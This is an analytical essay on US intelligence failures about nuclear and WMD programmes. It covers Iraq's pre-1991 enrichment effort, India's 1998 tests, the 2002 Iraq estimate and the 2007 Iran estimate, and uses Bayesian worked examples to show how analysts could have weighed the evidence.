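Iraq's main nuclear centre was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor there in 1981, Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 from under 1% to the roughly 90% that bomb designers prefer. Iraqi scientists built and tested their first enrichment machines at Tuwaitha while IAEA inspectors were checking two reactors on the same site.

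Davis and Kay, who had both served on inspection teams in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, explain in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) how Iraq's early nuclear effort was missed. IAEA safeguards covered the nuclear material that a country declared, but not its other buildings. Iraq also cheated in the buildings that were inspected, using a fuel bundle meant only for display to make about 3 grams of plutonium in the Soviet-built reactor.

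The IAEA could call for a special inspection elsewhere but had never done so. No member of the treaty had asked for one in Iraq or supplied data to justify one. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services, so they would probably have refused information if a government had offered it. As a result, the inspectors who could enter Tuwaitha and the people who had satellite photographs did not combine what they knew.

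Foreign companies had other information about the program. A Yugoslav firm put up the buildings at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where Iraq planned to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. A European foundry cast huge iron cores for the plant's magnets. Iraq ordered the cores in a crude shape to avoid suspicion, then finished them at home. Davis and Kay leave open whether intelligence agencies should have noticed how many such parts Iraq was buying.

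### A method that experts had dismissed

Iraq tried five enrichment methods and relied most on electromagnetic separation. In this method, a machine electrically charges uranium atoms and shoots them through a strong magnetic field, which bends their paths. Atoms of uranium-235 are slightly lighter than those of uranium-238, so they curve more tightly and can be caught separately. In Iraq's largest machines, the paths had a radius of 1.2 metres, and the radii for the two isotopes differed by only about 8 millimetres. Each machine handles very little uranium at a time, so a bomb programme needs dozens of them.

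The United States had used this method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and found it slow and inefficient. American analysts therefore discounted it, and most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Davis and Kay consider this a major error by the intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts.

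Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, describes a 1981 Iraqi evaluation that ranked electromagnetic separation first. Much of the technology was in the open literature, export controls did not cover the main equipment, and Iraqi engineers could build large stationary magnets more easily than fast-spinning rotors. Iraq also had cheap hydroelectric power to spare. In a technical form of mirror imaging, the experts judged methods by their efficiency, while Iraq wanted one it could build without much help or attention. They also overlooked how far modern computer controls could improve on the machines of the 1940s.

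The mistake was easier to make because the evidence for centrifuges was real. Iraq had bought special steel and machine tools to build them from German and Swiss suppliers. Analysts who had found one good explanation of how Iraq would enrich uranium had little reason to look for another, even though a country can pursue two methods at once.

An analyst could have thought electromagnetic separation unlikely and still kept it in mind. Suppose an analyst gave it a 2% chance, then learned that a large new building used an extraordinary amount of electricity. If the analyst judged this 20 times as probable with the method in use as without it, the probability would rise to 29%, enough to justify a closer look. For an analyst who had ruled the method out, the probability would have stayed at zero. But Iraq had buried the power lines to Tarmiya to hide the site's electricity use, so even an open-minded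 analyst might never have received this clue.

The physicist André Gsponer says in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen electromagnetic separation. Iraqi scientists had begun related work in the 1970s, but by Albright's account Iraq formally adopted the method only in late 1981. Gsponer did not write a report about his conclusion until 1995, four years after inspectors had revealed the programme. His claim is therefore weak evidence that analysts could have known.

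### What the war and the inspections revealed

In 1989 and 1990 American agencies knew of only two nuclear locations in Iraq, Tuwaitha and a plant at Al Qaim that extracted uranium from phosphate ore. The Defense Intelligence Agency admitted this in its *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991), prepared by the chairman of the interagency committee on atomic intelligence.

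During the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American aircraft diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment, which convinced the coalition that the site was important. Heavy air raids destroyed Tarmiya and an identical, unfinished plant at Ash Sharqat. Another nuclear site, Furat, escaped attack because analysts took it for an ordinary industrial plant, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) reported. Analysts had seen both Tarmiya and Furat, so they erred at least partly in interpreting what they saw.

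The ceasefire terms gave inspectors far wider rights than the treaty had given them, and let them use intelligence from governments. In May 1991 the first team found that Tarmiya could not have been a centrifuge or missile plant. Its main building had enough electrical equipment for the heavy industry of a small town, and other buildings were fitted out for chemistry. A defector who said he had worked as an engineer on a huge electromagnetic project helped the inspectors understand what they had found.

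On June 28 inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound in Fallujah. Guards kept them out of most of it but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. The trucks were carrying parts of the separation machines. Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes but still denied that it meant to build a weapon. *Iraq's bomb* reports that Iraq's ambassador to the IAEA said the inspectors were guessing about a weapons programme that did not exist. Less than a week later, in September, inspectors found bomb design calculations in Baghdad.

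### How close was Iraq to a bomb?

The scale of these discoveries gave the impression that American agencies had been wrong about everything. They had in fact suspected a weapons programme. A CIA assessment from July 1990, which The Black Vault has since published, judged that Iraq's purchases strongly suggested one existed. Their estimates of timing also look better than their knowledge of the sites:

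| Estimate | What Iraq might achieve | When |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate, November 1989 | A nuclear device, with foreign help | Mid-to-late 1990s |
| Special estimate, as reported in November 1990 | A crude device, in a crash programme | Six months to a year |
| Davis and Kay, 1992 | Enough material for a bomb | 18–30 months |
| Albright, revised 2002 | Enough home-made material for a bomb | 1992 or mid-1993 at the earliest, probably at least a year or two later |
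| Albright, revised 2002 | A device from diverted reactor fuel | Summer to end of 1991 at the earliest |

Davis and Kay's estimate of 18 to 30 months, counted from the start of the bombing in January 1991, gives a date between mid-1992 and mid-1993. This is close to Albright's earliest dates, which assume that the machines would work as designed. But only eight of the 70 large separators planned for Tarmiya were running, and in their best month they produced about 5% of their designed output.

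Inspectors had just exposed an underestimate of Iraq's nuclear effort, but they at first misunderstood some of the production figures, and their own first estimates of Iraq's output were probably too high. Iraq told them that its test machines had an "availability" of 35%, which they took to mean the share of time the machines ran at full output. Iraq meant the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected. Albright calculated that the machines effectively ran at their design level only 15% of the time in 1990. American agencies overestimated Iraq far more seriously in 2002.

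If Albright is right, Iraq would probably not have had enough home-made material until about 1993 to 1995. The 1989 estimate would then have been only a little late, or even correct, although the State and Energy Departments had dissented in favour of the late 1990s. But the analysts did not know Iraq's main method or its main plants, so their estimate was of little use to a pilot choosing targets or an inspector deciding which building to enter.

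President George H. W. Bush and his advisers cited the crash-programme estimate of a possible early Iraqi bomb while they were building support for war. In *Testimony*, Milhollin (1990), who ran a private group that tracked the spread of nuclear weapons, told the Senate that they were misleading the public. He reasoned that Iraq could make a bomb quickly only with material from abroad. The administration had offered no evidence of a secret foreign supplier, and taking the enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for Iraq's reactors would alert the world. The IAEA had inspected that fuel the week before and said that none was missing.

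Iraq's leaders had ordered such a diversion in mid-August 1990, aiming to build a weapon within six months. Outsiders learned of the order only after the official in charge of Iraq's weapons industries defected in 1995. Even if the IAEA's statement about the fuel was true, it gave no information about the plan. Milhollin's objection was fair on the public evidence, but the administration's interest in a frightening estimate did not make the estimate wrong. The agencies deserve little credit for discovering the plan, since their review in November 1990 treated a crash programme only as a possibility.

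### India's tests of May 1998

India had exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. In late 1995 American satellites detected signs that India was preparing another test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, although the photographs were "as clear as mud", according to declassified documents published by Burr (2013). The US government protested, and India held off testing.

In March 1998 the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, came to power leading a coalition. The BJP's manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) recounts that a CIA paper of April 13 nevertheless suggested that a change in India's nuclear policy was not imminent. On May 11 and 13, India announced a total of five tests.

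George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to investigate. Jeremiah's report was still classified in 2006, but he described his findings at a press conference (CIA 1998). He said that intelligence officials and policymakers had both assumed that the BJP would behave like a Western party, which might drop a campaign promise once it saw the consequences of keeping it. They could not see why India would give up economic benefits to test. But the party was "dead serious", and its previous government had lasted only 13 days, which gave it a reason to act fast.

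Ignorance of India does not fully explain why analysts held this view. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) quotes a respected scholar who wrote after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonize the United States by going openly nuclear. One of Jeremiah's recommendations was that the agencies consult outside experts more systematically, but outside experts can share the agencies' mistakes, as independent experts also did about Iraq's enrichment method.

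Collection was also thin. Agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly, and gave higher priority to hostile "rogue states". Only one analyst was regularly assigned to the problem. Jeremiah called American human intelligence "seriously limited" and said that nobody had looked at a great deal of the material the agencies collected. An unread photograph is neither clearly a collection failure nor clearly an analytic one, because the agency has the evidence but no analyst has assessed it. Different agencies ran different collection systems, and Jeremiah found that they did not coordinate well enough to direct several systems at one target.

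India worked hard to defeat the systems that did watch Pokhran. The American protest in 1995 had shown Indian officials some of what the satellites could see, and they avoided repeating those signs. They also told few people about the plan. Indian leaders told American visitors that they were reviewing national security policy and would not act hastily. Jeremiah thought that some of India's leaders did not know about the tests, so some of these assurances may have been sincere. But a government would have said much the same thing whether or not it was planning a test, so analysts should have given the assurances very little weight.

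Asked how far the surprise was an American failure and how far an Indian success, Jeremiah answered, "About equal."

The test ban's monitoring network, then still under construction, could not have warned of the tests because seismometers record an explosion only after it happens. Stations abroad clearly recorded the explosions of May 11 but no signal from the two much smaller ones that India said it conducted on May 13. The lack of a signal is consistent with a very small explosion or with none, so outsiders had to rely largely on India's word for those two tests.

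### What could an analyst have known?

Jeremiah assigned ten analysts and three assistants to review the evidence on India for about five days. They could piece together signs that something was happening, but they already knew that India had tested and which weeks to study. Similar activity had gone on at the Pokhran test site through much of the 1990s without a test. An analyst who raised the alarm each time would have been wrong repeatedly, so it was reasonable to treat activity there as weak evidence of a coming test.

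The election was better evidence, and the winning party's public manifesto had promised to "induct" nuclear weapons. India had gone 24 years without a test, which suggests a starting probability of about 4% a year. Suppose an analyst judged that a new government with this pledge was ten times as likely to precede a year with a test as a year without one. The probability of a test within a year would rise to about 29%. An analyst could have argued for a lower figure because every major Indian party wanted to keep the nuclear option open, the new prime minister had a moderate reputation, and a promise to "induct" weapons was not literally a promise to test them. No analyst could have predicted the date of May 11 from this evidence. But even a 15% chance would have justified watching the test site more closely, a much less drastic step than making an accusation.

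Analysts' main error of inference was therefore failing to treat the election as a reason to collect more intelligence. More collection might not have caught the preparations, because India was hiding them well. Jeremiah doubted that a warning would have persuaded India to stop.

Critics disagreed about how harshly to judge the agencies. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Chairman Richard Shelby Comments on the Jeremiah Report* (1998), Senator Richard Shelby called the failure "colossal" and said the report showed a pattern of complacency. Jeremiah, asked about complacency the same day, said the word was unfair because people had been working on the problem but looking for the wrong signs.

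Agencies did better when they expected a test. When Pakistan responded with its own explosions on May 28, a Pentagon spokesman said the United States had monitored the preparations "very, very closely" (Nautilus Institute, *Pentagon Spokesman Daily Briefing May 28*, 1998). The comparison is imperfect because India's tests had made Pakistan's response much easier to predict.

American agencies had already missed India's first test, in 1974. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) includes a State Department warning from January 1972 that India might well hide its preparations successfully, because the United States was making only a modest effort to look. That August, a special intelligence estimate put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even". An official review later criticized this as waffling and said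 the estimate's own findings supported odds of 60 to 40.

The difference between 50% and 60% was too small to explain the surprise. Either figure was a reason to search harder, but reporting on the subject declined during the 20 months before the test, and each agency assumed that another was responsible for finding firm evidence. The lessons officials listed in January 1975 included giving nuclear proliferation a higher priority and making sure that interpreters examined the satellite images analysts had requested. Jeremiah made much the same recommendations in 1998.

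## How did so many agencies wrongly conclude in 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons?

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and any missile with a range over 150 kilometres. UN inspectors left in 1998, after Iraq stopped cooperating. In October 2002, while Congress was debating military action, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on what Iraq had done since. Its declassified *Key Judgments* (2002) concluded that Iraq was defying all of these bans.

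The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country after the invasion of March 2003. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb then compared its findings with the estimate. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005, shows that the agencies were right about little except the missiles:

| Weapons | Estimate, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group |
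|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq was rebuilding its programme and, if unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Chemical | Production had resumed; Iraq probably had 100–500 tonnes of agent | No substantial stockpile; no credible sign of new production |
| Biological | Iraq had agents and mobile production plants; most of the programme was larger than before 1991 | No stockpile and no mobile plants |
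| Missiles | Iraq was deploying missiles that broke the range limit, and perhaps hiding a few dozen Scuds | Missiles that broke the limit; no Scuds |

The agencies had only moderate confidence in the nuclear judgment, but high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Iraq was in fact breaking its obligations, through its missiles and its failure to account properly for its old weapons, and the agencies would have been right if they had reported only those breaches.

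### From a reasonable suspicion to a presumption

Analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had lied to inspectors after 1991 and could not account for stocks it had once declared. The WMD Commission does not blame the analysts for starting from this history, but it criticises them because they came to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. The Security Council could fairly put the burden of proof on Iraq, but a legal burden does not change the probability that weapons exist.

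The lack of evidence did little to weaken the presumption, because analysts remembered how much Iraq had hidden before 1991. In the estimate, the agencies wrote that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was so good at deception. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, quotes a memo in which the CIA took inspectors' "years of fruitless searches" for the supposed biological production units as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. He argues that the American and British agencies treated concealment as a fact when they should have tested it as a hypothesis. They never asked what they would expect to see if Iraq had nothing to hide.

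Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers dismissed this as disinformation. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, told interviewers after defecting in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material. Jervis finds it puzzling that the agencies gave Kamel's testimony so little weight.

Analysts also mistook an increase in satellite coverage for an increase in Iraqi activity, because they did not know how much the coverage had grown. Between 2001 and 2002 the United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites and began photographing ammunition depots that it had not regularly watched before. If lorries visit a depot one day in ten, they will appear in about two of 20 daily photographs and about five of 50, even if nothing at the depot has changed.

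Analysts told the commission that they had leaned further towards the worst case because war was approaching and American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. They did not explain this in the estimate, so a policymaker who read it and then made a separate allowance for the danger would have counted it twice.

### Building on uncertain judgments

The WMD Commission uses the term "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. The agencies estimated Iraq's stockpile of chemical agent at 100 to 500 tonnes, based largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts and its capacity to make more. They then judged that Iraq had added much of this stock in the past year, because satellite photographs seemed to show it moving chemical munitions between depots. After the war, imagery specialists concluded that the photographs probably showed ordinary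 maintenance and supply work. The agencies had admitted having "little specific information" on the stockpile, but they did not make clear how much of their estimate was inference.

Specialists in one field also relied on uncertain judgments from another. A senior chemical weapons analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then a source known as Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator, reported that Iraq had mobile biological plants. The chemical analysts reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

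That inference was sound as long as they remembered that the biological programme was itself uncertain. Suppose there was a 60% chance of a biological programme, and that a chemical programme was 80% likely with a biological one and 30% likely without. The chance of a chemical programme would then be 60% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3). An analyst who treated the biological programme as certain would put the chance of a chemical programme at 80%.

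Jervis partly defends the analysts, arguing that several ambiguous reports can together make a good case if each has some chance of being true. But this works only if the reports are independent, and in Iraq one fabricator's claims supported the belief in two different programmes.

The agencies had few occasions to re-examine their premises. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, they had produced no in-depth joint assessment of Iraq's weapons since December 2000. They wrote the 2002 estimate in a hurry after senators asked for it that September. The WMD Commission thinks the haste made little difference to the conclusions. This is plausible, since more time would not have helped people who took the same premises for granted. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, judged that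 the agencies had a broadly accurate picture of the nuclear programme before 2002 but overestimated the chemical and biological weapons, possibly because they assumed that old stocks had not decayed, a premise that needed checking much earlier.

### The inspectors find nothing

Iraq let UN inspectors return in late 2002. American agencies judged that Saddam had agreed partly because he was confident he could hide his weapons, so they already had an explanation if the inspectors found none. The inspectors found nothing at a supposed biological weapons plant. They also saw Iraqis using aluminium tubes in artillery rockets, although most American agencies thought the tubes were for enriching uranium. Neither American nor British agencies reassessed their conclusions. Jervis reports that the British inquiry led by Lord Butler thought this lack of interest "odd".

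How much the inspections should have changed the agencies' minds depends on how likely the inspectors were to miss real weapons. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure in October that Iraq had them, which is odds of 9 to 1. If Iraq had no weapons, the inspectors were bound to find none. The odds after an empty-handed search are therefore 9 times the chance that real weapons would have escaped notice, to 1:

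| Chance that inspectors would miss real weapons | Probability of weapons after they found none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 89% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 5% | 31% |

Inspectors might well have missed banned weapons. They had time to follow up only about half of the leads that Britain gave them, and the United States may have held back some of its own. A few old shells would have been easy to hide. But the agencies had described hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent and a large biological programme, which would have been much harder to conceal from inspectors who could arrive without warning. It seems fair to assume a 50% chance that inspectors would miss a small leftover stock, and a chance of 20% or less that they would miss the arsenal in the estimate. On those assumptions, the inspections should have lowered the probability of a small stock to about 80%, and the probability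 of the full arsenal to below two-thirds.

The visits should also have made analysts trust particular informants less. If an informant names a building and inspectors find nothing there, analysts have reason to doubt the informant's other reports, even if Iraq has weapons elsewhere.

Jervis suspects that many analysts stopped examining the evidence closely once they saw that their governments were committed to war. He considers this the best evidence that politics affected the analysis, but it cannot explain how the agencies first reached their conclusions.

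### Why would a ruler without weapons obstruct inspectors?

Saddam ordered the destruction of his undeclared weapons in July 1991, after the first inspections proved more thorough than he had expected. Iraq kept no records that could later prove the destruction. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted sanctions lifted, which required him to show that he had disarmed, but also wanted to preserve doubt about his weapons, which might deter Iran. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran, relied on this account when he called Saddam deliberately ambiguous.

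Historians who have worked in the captured Iraqi archives dispute the idea that Saddam bluffed about having banned weapons. Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, writes that scholars have found no sign of such a bluff in millions of pages of records. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told the regime's leaders, "We have nothing; not even one screw." The Iraqi general who had described a policy of "deterrence by doubt" later retracted the claim.

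Helfont thinks Saddam obstructed inspectors largely because he feared a coup. After the war, Saddam had given the job of hiding weapons to the Special Security Organization, which also protected him from plots. To prove that the deception had ended, he would have had to open this organization to the inspectors. American intelligence had infiltrated the inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him.

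*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Saddam also had little to gain from honesty, because sanctions were likely to continue whether Iraq revealed more about its past programmes or kept denying them. Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their subordinates, so disorder could look like deliberate deceit.

The archives are better evidence than the interviews of what Saddam told his officials, because captured generals had reasons to claim he had deceived them. But he may still have privately hoped that Iran would stay unsure whether he had weapons. An analyst in 2002 had little need to know which motive was stronger, because either could lead a ruler without weapons to obstruct inspectors. Suppose that before considering the obstruction, an analyst thought there was a 50% chance that Saddam had weapons, and a 90% chance that he would obstruct inspectors if he did. If the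 analyst thought there was only a 10% chance that he would obstruct them without weapons, the obstruction would raise the chance of weapons to 90%. If the analyst thought there was a 60% chance that he would obstruct them without weapons, the chance of weapons would rise only to 60%.

The agencies made the same mistake with intercepted orders to clean up sites before inspectors arrived. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented them to the Security Council in February 2003 as evidence of a cover-up. According to Helfont, Iraqi records show that officials feared inspectors would detect residue from a programme that had ended long before.

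In twelve years the American agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. A 1993 estimate had listed his refusal to comply fully with the UN among its assumptions. The senior intelligence officer for the region told the commission that the opposite idea was so remote from analysts' thinking that it would have been hard to publish even as an exercise. Weapons specialists wrote most of the assessments and regional experts played a lesser role, so few people were responsible for connecting the weapons to Saddam's fears. In a retrospective quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), the CIA admitted that its analysts had not spent enough time on the possibility that Iraq had changed. It also accepted that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate.

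### Was it groupthink?

The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed "group think" in its July 2004 report. It meant a shared presumption that Iraq had an active and growing weapons programme, which led people throughout the agencies to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive. The psychologist Irving Janis, who made the term famous in the 1970s, had used it more narrowly, for small, close-knit groups whose members want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically.

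Jervis says that groupthink in this sense is the wrong diagnosis. Many people worked on Iraq in relative isolation, and the groups that met were often large, with changing members. Agencies also disagreed with one another. The State Department's analysts did not accept that the evidence showed a revived nuclear programme, the Energy Department rejected the majority's view of the tubes, and Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq had designed its drones to spread germs. Nor can pressure to agree in American meetings explain why foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, also believed that Iraq had active programmes.

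In the published dissents to the 2002 estimate, no agency questioned whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The agencies shared that assumption, and they also shared evidence. According to the WMD Commission, allied services exchanged reports without naming the sources, so several services could rely on the same informant and mistake their agreement for confirmation. The commission called this "groupthink" on an international scale, although that term usually describes close-knit groups, and these services were not one.

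The committee was still right that social pressure discouraged some ideas. The commission found that certain possibilities seemed too disreputable to raise. But the pressure came from the whole profession's sense of what was sensible, so an analyst could not have escaped it by joining a different team.

### What the inquiries blamed

The official inquiries agreed that the agencies had been too certain, but they criticized different parts of the work. The Senate committee concentrated on whether the underlying reports supported each judgment. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) recounts the committee's finding that the estimate's main judgments either overstated those reports or were not supported by them. The Silberman-Robb commission gave more weight to the failure to collect good intelligence and check sources. The agencies had even used reports from an informant they had already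 identified as a fabricator. Butler's inquiry noted, among other problems, that readers of British assessments thought "likely" and "probable" meant different things, while the writers used them interchangeably.

Jervis thinks the Senate committee was the most affected by hindsight. It tended to treat inferences as reasonable only if they had turned out to be correct, and to regard "analytical judgments" as a poor substitute for direct reports. But direct, unambiguous reports are rare, and analysts could say very little without inference. He thinks the committee would not have written the same report if troops had found the weapons. The criticism of using the known fabricator's reports would still have been valid, because using them was a mistake whether or not Iraq had weapons.

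### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

Jervis argues that without these errors the agencies would have been less certain but would have reached much the same conclusion, that Saddam seemed to be pursuing banned weapons of every kind and probably had some. He compares the evidence to a case good enough to win a civil suit against Saddam but not to convict him of a crime. The truth was so strange that nobody at the time, including opponents of the war, suggested anything close to it. The WMD Commission largely agrees, and accepts that a serious study of Saddam's motives would probably still have reached the wrong answer.

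The best reply to Jervis starts from another of the commission's findings, that analysts accepted weak evidence because they had never considered that Saddam might be telling the truth. Jervis asks what careful analysts would have concluded from roughly the same evidence, but such analysts would also have questioned Curveball sooner, and the chemical specialists might have kept growing more doubtful. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said that without the tubes they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. If they had judged the tubes correctly, they would have dropped that conclusion, although they still could not have shown that Iraq had no programme.

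Jervis's argument is also stronger for October 2002 than for March 2003. Suppose a careful estimate in October had put the chance that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons at 75%. If inspectors had a 50% chance of missing them, finding nothing should have lowered the estimate to 60%. If they had a 20% chance of missing them, it should have fallen to about 38%, too low to say that Iraq "probably" had the weapons. The UN withdrew its inspectors just before the invasion began. A few more months of searching would have helped analysts choose between those estimates.

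## Did the Iraq failure distort the 2007 estimate on Iran?

In November 2007, five years after wrongly concluding that Iraq possessed banned weapons, the US intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Treverton's case study for the CIA, *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013), quotes President George W. Bush wondering whether the agencies were "trying so hard to avoid repeating its mistake on Iraq" that they had underestimated Iran. Bush was describing overcorrection, in which reacting to one kind of error makes the opposite kind more likely.

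### Moving the threshold

After a failure, analysts may get better at telling violators from innocent states, or they and their managers may only change how much evidence they demand before making a finding. Two rates distinguish these changes: the hit rate, which is the share of violations that analysts report, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent cases that they report as violations.

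Suppose analysts give each suspected country a score for how guilty it looks. Innocent countries average 40 and violators average 60, and in both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The rates then depend on the score at which analysts report a violation:

| Evidence | Analysts report a violation at | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 60 or more | 50% | 2% |
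| Same | 50 or more | 84% | 16% |
| Same | 40 or more | 98% | 50% |
| Better (violators average 70) | 55 or more | 93% | 7% |

Analysts who had missed half the violators could lower their threshold from 60 to 40 and miss almost none. With 50 violators and 950 innocent states, they would catch 24 more violators but make about 450 more false accusations. Better evidence makes the two groups easier to tell apart, so analysts can miss fewer violators and make fewer false accusations than they would with the middle threshold.

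Moving a threshold is sometimes justified. A failure may teach officials that a missed violation does more harm than they had thought. That is a good reason to act on weaker evidence, but not to raise the estimated probability of a violation.

### From 1991 to 2002

Iraq is the usual example of overcorrection. Before the 1991 war, US agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear effort, and in 2002 they described programmes that no longer existed. *Policy Disruption by NIE* (2008), published by the American foreign policy institute FPRI, argues that the agencies made the second error "to compensate" for the first. By 2002 analysts did want proof that Iraq had no weapons, as one would expect if they had come to need less evidence to conclude that it had them.

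However, the agencies had not become more suspicious of every country. In 1998, between the two Iraq errors, they failed to expect India's nuclear tests. They had learned mainly to suspect Iraq, and much of that suspicion was sound, since a government that has hidden a large programme once is more likely to be hiding another. Their mistake was to keep the suspicion almost unchanged after Iraq's circumstances had changed.

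The agencies also had worse evidence in 2002. The departure of UN inspectors in 1998 made it harder to tell whether Iraq was armed, and that makes errors more common wherever analysts set the threshold for finding a violation. A fabricator's reports and the misread aluminium tubes made Iraq look even guiltier. The agencies might therefore have wrongly concluded that Iraq was armed even with the threshold they used before 1991. Overcorrection probably contributed, but it is impossible to tell how much from one country's history.

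### What did the agencies mean by "nuclear weapons program"?

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The IAEA found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, which it resumed in January 2006.

In May 2005, US agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons". Their next estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), began its key judgments with the finding, also made with high confidence, that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program".

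A footnote in the estimate defined Iran's "program" as work on designing and building a weapon, together with secret uranium conversion and enrichment. The definition excluded Iran's declared enrichment, although the same centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Making that material takes longer than designing the weapon, so Iran could halt its "program" and still get closer to a bomb. Treverton criticizes the agencies for not explaining this in the key judgments.

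The agencies' confidence also varied from one judgment to the next:

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Until autumn 2003, military bodies were working under government direction to develop nuclear weapons | High |
| Iran halted this work in autumn 2003, for at least several years | High |
| The halt covered the entire weapons programme | Only moderate, according to the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council |
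| Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing weapons | Moderate to high |
| Iran currently intended to develop weapons | "We do not know" |

The estimate contained a serious accusation about what Iran did before 2003, although many readers thought it cleared Iran. The agencies were much less sure whether Iran was developing a weapon in 2007, which was the question that mattered most for policy.

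### The evidence that changed the judgment

In early June 2007 Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, received a nearly finished draft that, unlike the final estimate, reached essentially the same conclusions as in 2005. He then stopped the process because of new intelligence from a collection effort that had lasted years. Analysts checked the new reports against the old ones and re-examined their earlier assessments.

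The analysts worried that Iran had planted the information. In Fingar and Bruno's interview *Fingar: Iran Nuclear Assessment Strong*, Fingar said that three teams had run counterintelligence checks and that the information did not come from a single source or document. The finished estimate had 140 pages and about 1,500 source notes, and an annex gave other interpretations of the new intelligence. Rules adopted after the Iraq failure also required the agencies that collected the intelligence to assess the credibility of their own sources in writing.

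The new evidence had to be strong to justify so large a change. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure in June that the weapons programme was still active, and 90% sure in November that it had stopped. The odds of an active programme would have gone from 9:1 to 1:9, so the new evidence would have to be 81 times as probable if the programme had stopped as if it were still active. Four reports, each three times as probable after a halt, would be enough if they were independent, but not if they all relied on one deceived official. Fingar's statement about multiple sources therefore matters, but outsiders cannot check how independent the sources were because the full estimate is still classified.

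### How the first sentence was read

The heads of the intelligence agencies approved the estimate on November 27, expecting it to stay secret. They put the halt first because it was the largest change from earlier estimates, and new analytic standards required them to draw attention to such changes. Bush then decided to declassify the key judgments, partly because he expected them to leak, and the government released them on December 3.

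The estimate's opening clause, which said that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program, got much more attention than the rest. Bush called it "eye-popping". Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, claimed a "great victory", and Bush thought other governments became less willing to impose new sanctions. Yet the agencies had attributed the halt mainly to international pressure, which was a reason to maintain it.

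Fingar later said that he would have framed the judgments differently for the public, explaining that Iran was still producing nuclear material and developing missiles. Arms Control Wonk's *Fingar on the 2007 Iran NIE* (2009) records his intended message to policymakers, that time was short but they seemed to have a way to deal with Iran without using force. He could have foreseen a wider audience because, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, Congress had asked for an unclassified summary if the agencies could write one without exposing their sources. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer, told an NPR reporter that drafters usually negotiate at length over what goes in the first sentence (KPBS, 2008).

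The Iraq failure thus affected the estimate's presentation. Officials had tightened the rules for estimates because of what went wrong in 2002, and one unintended result was an opening sentence that most non-specialists could not put in context.

### Were the analysts making amends?

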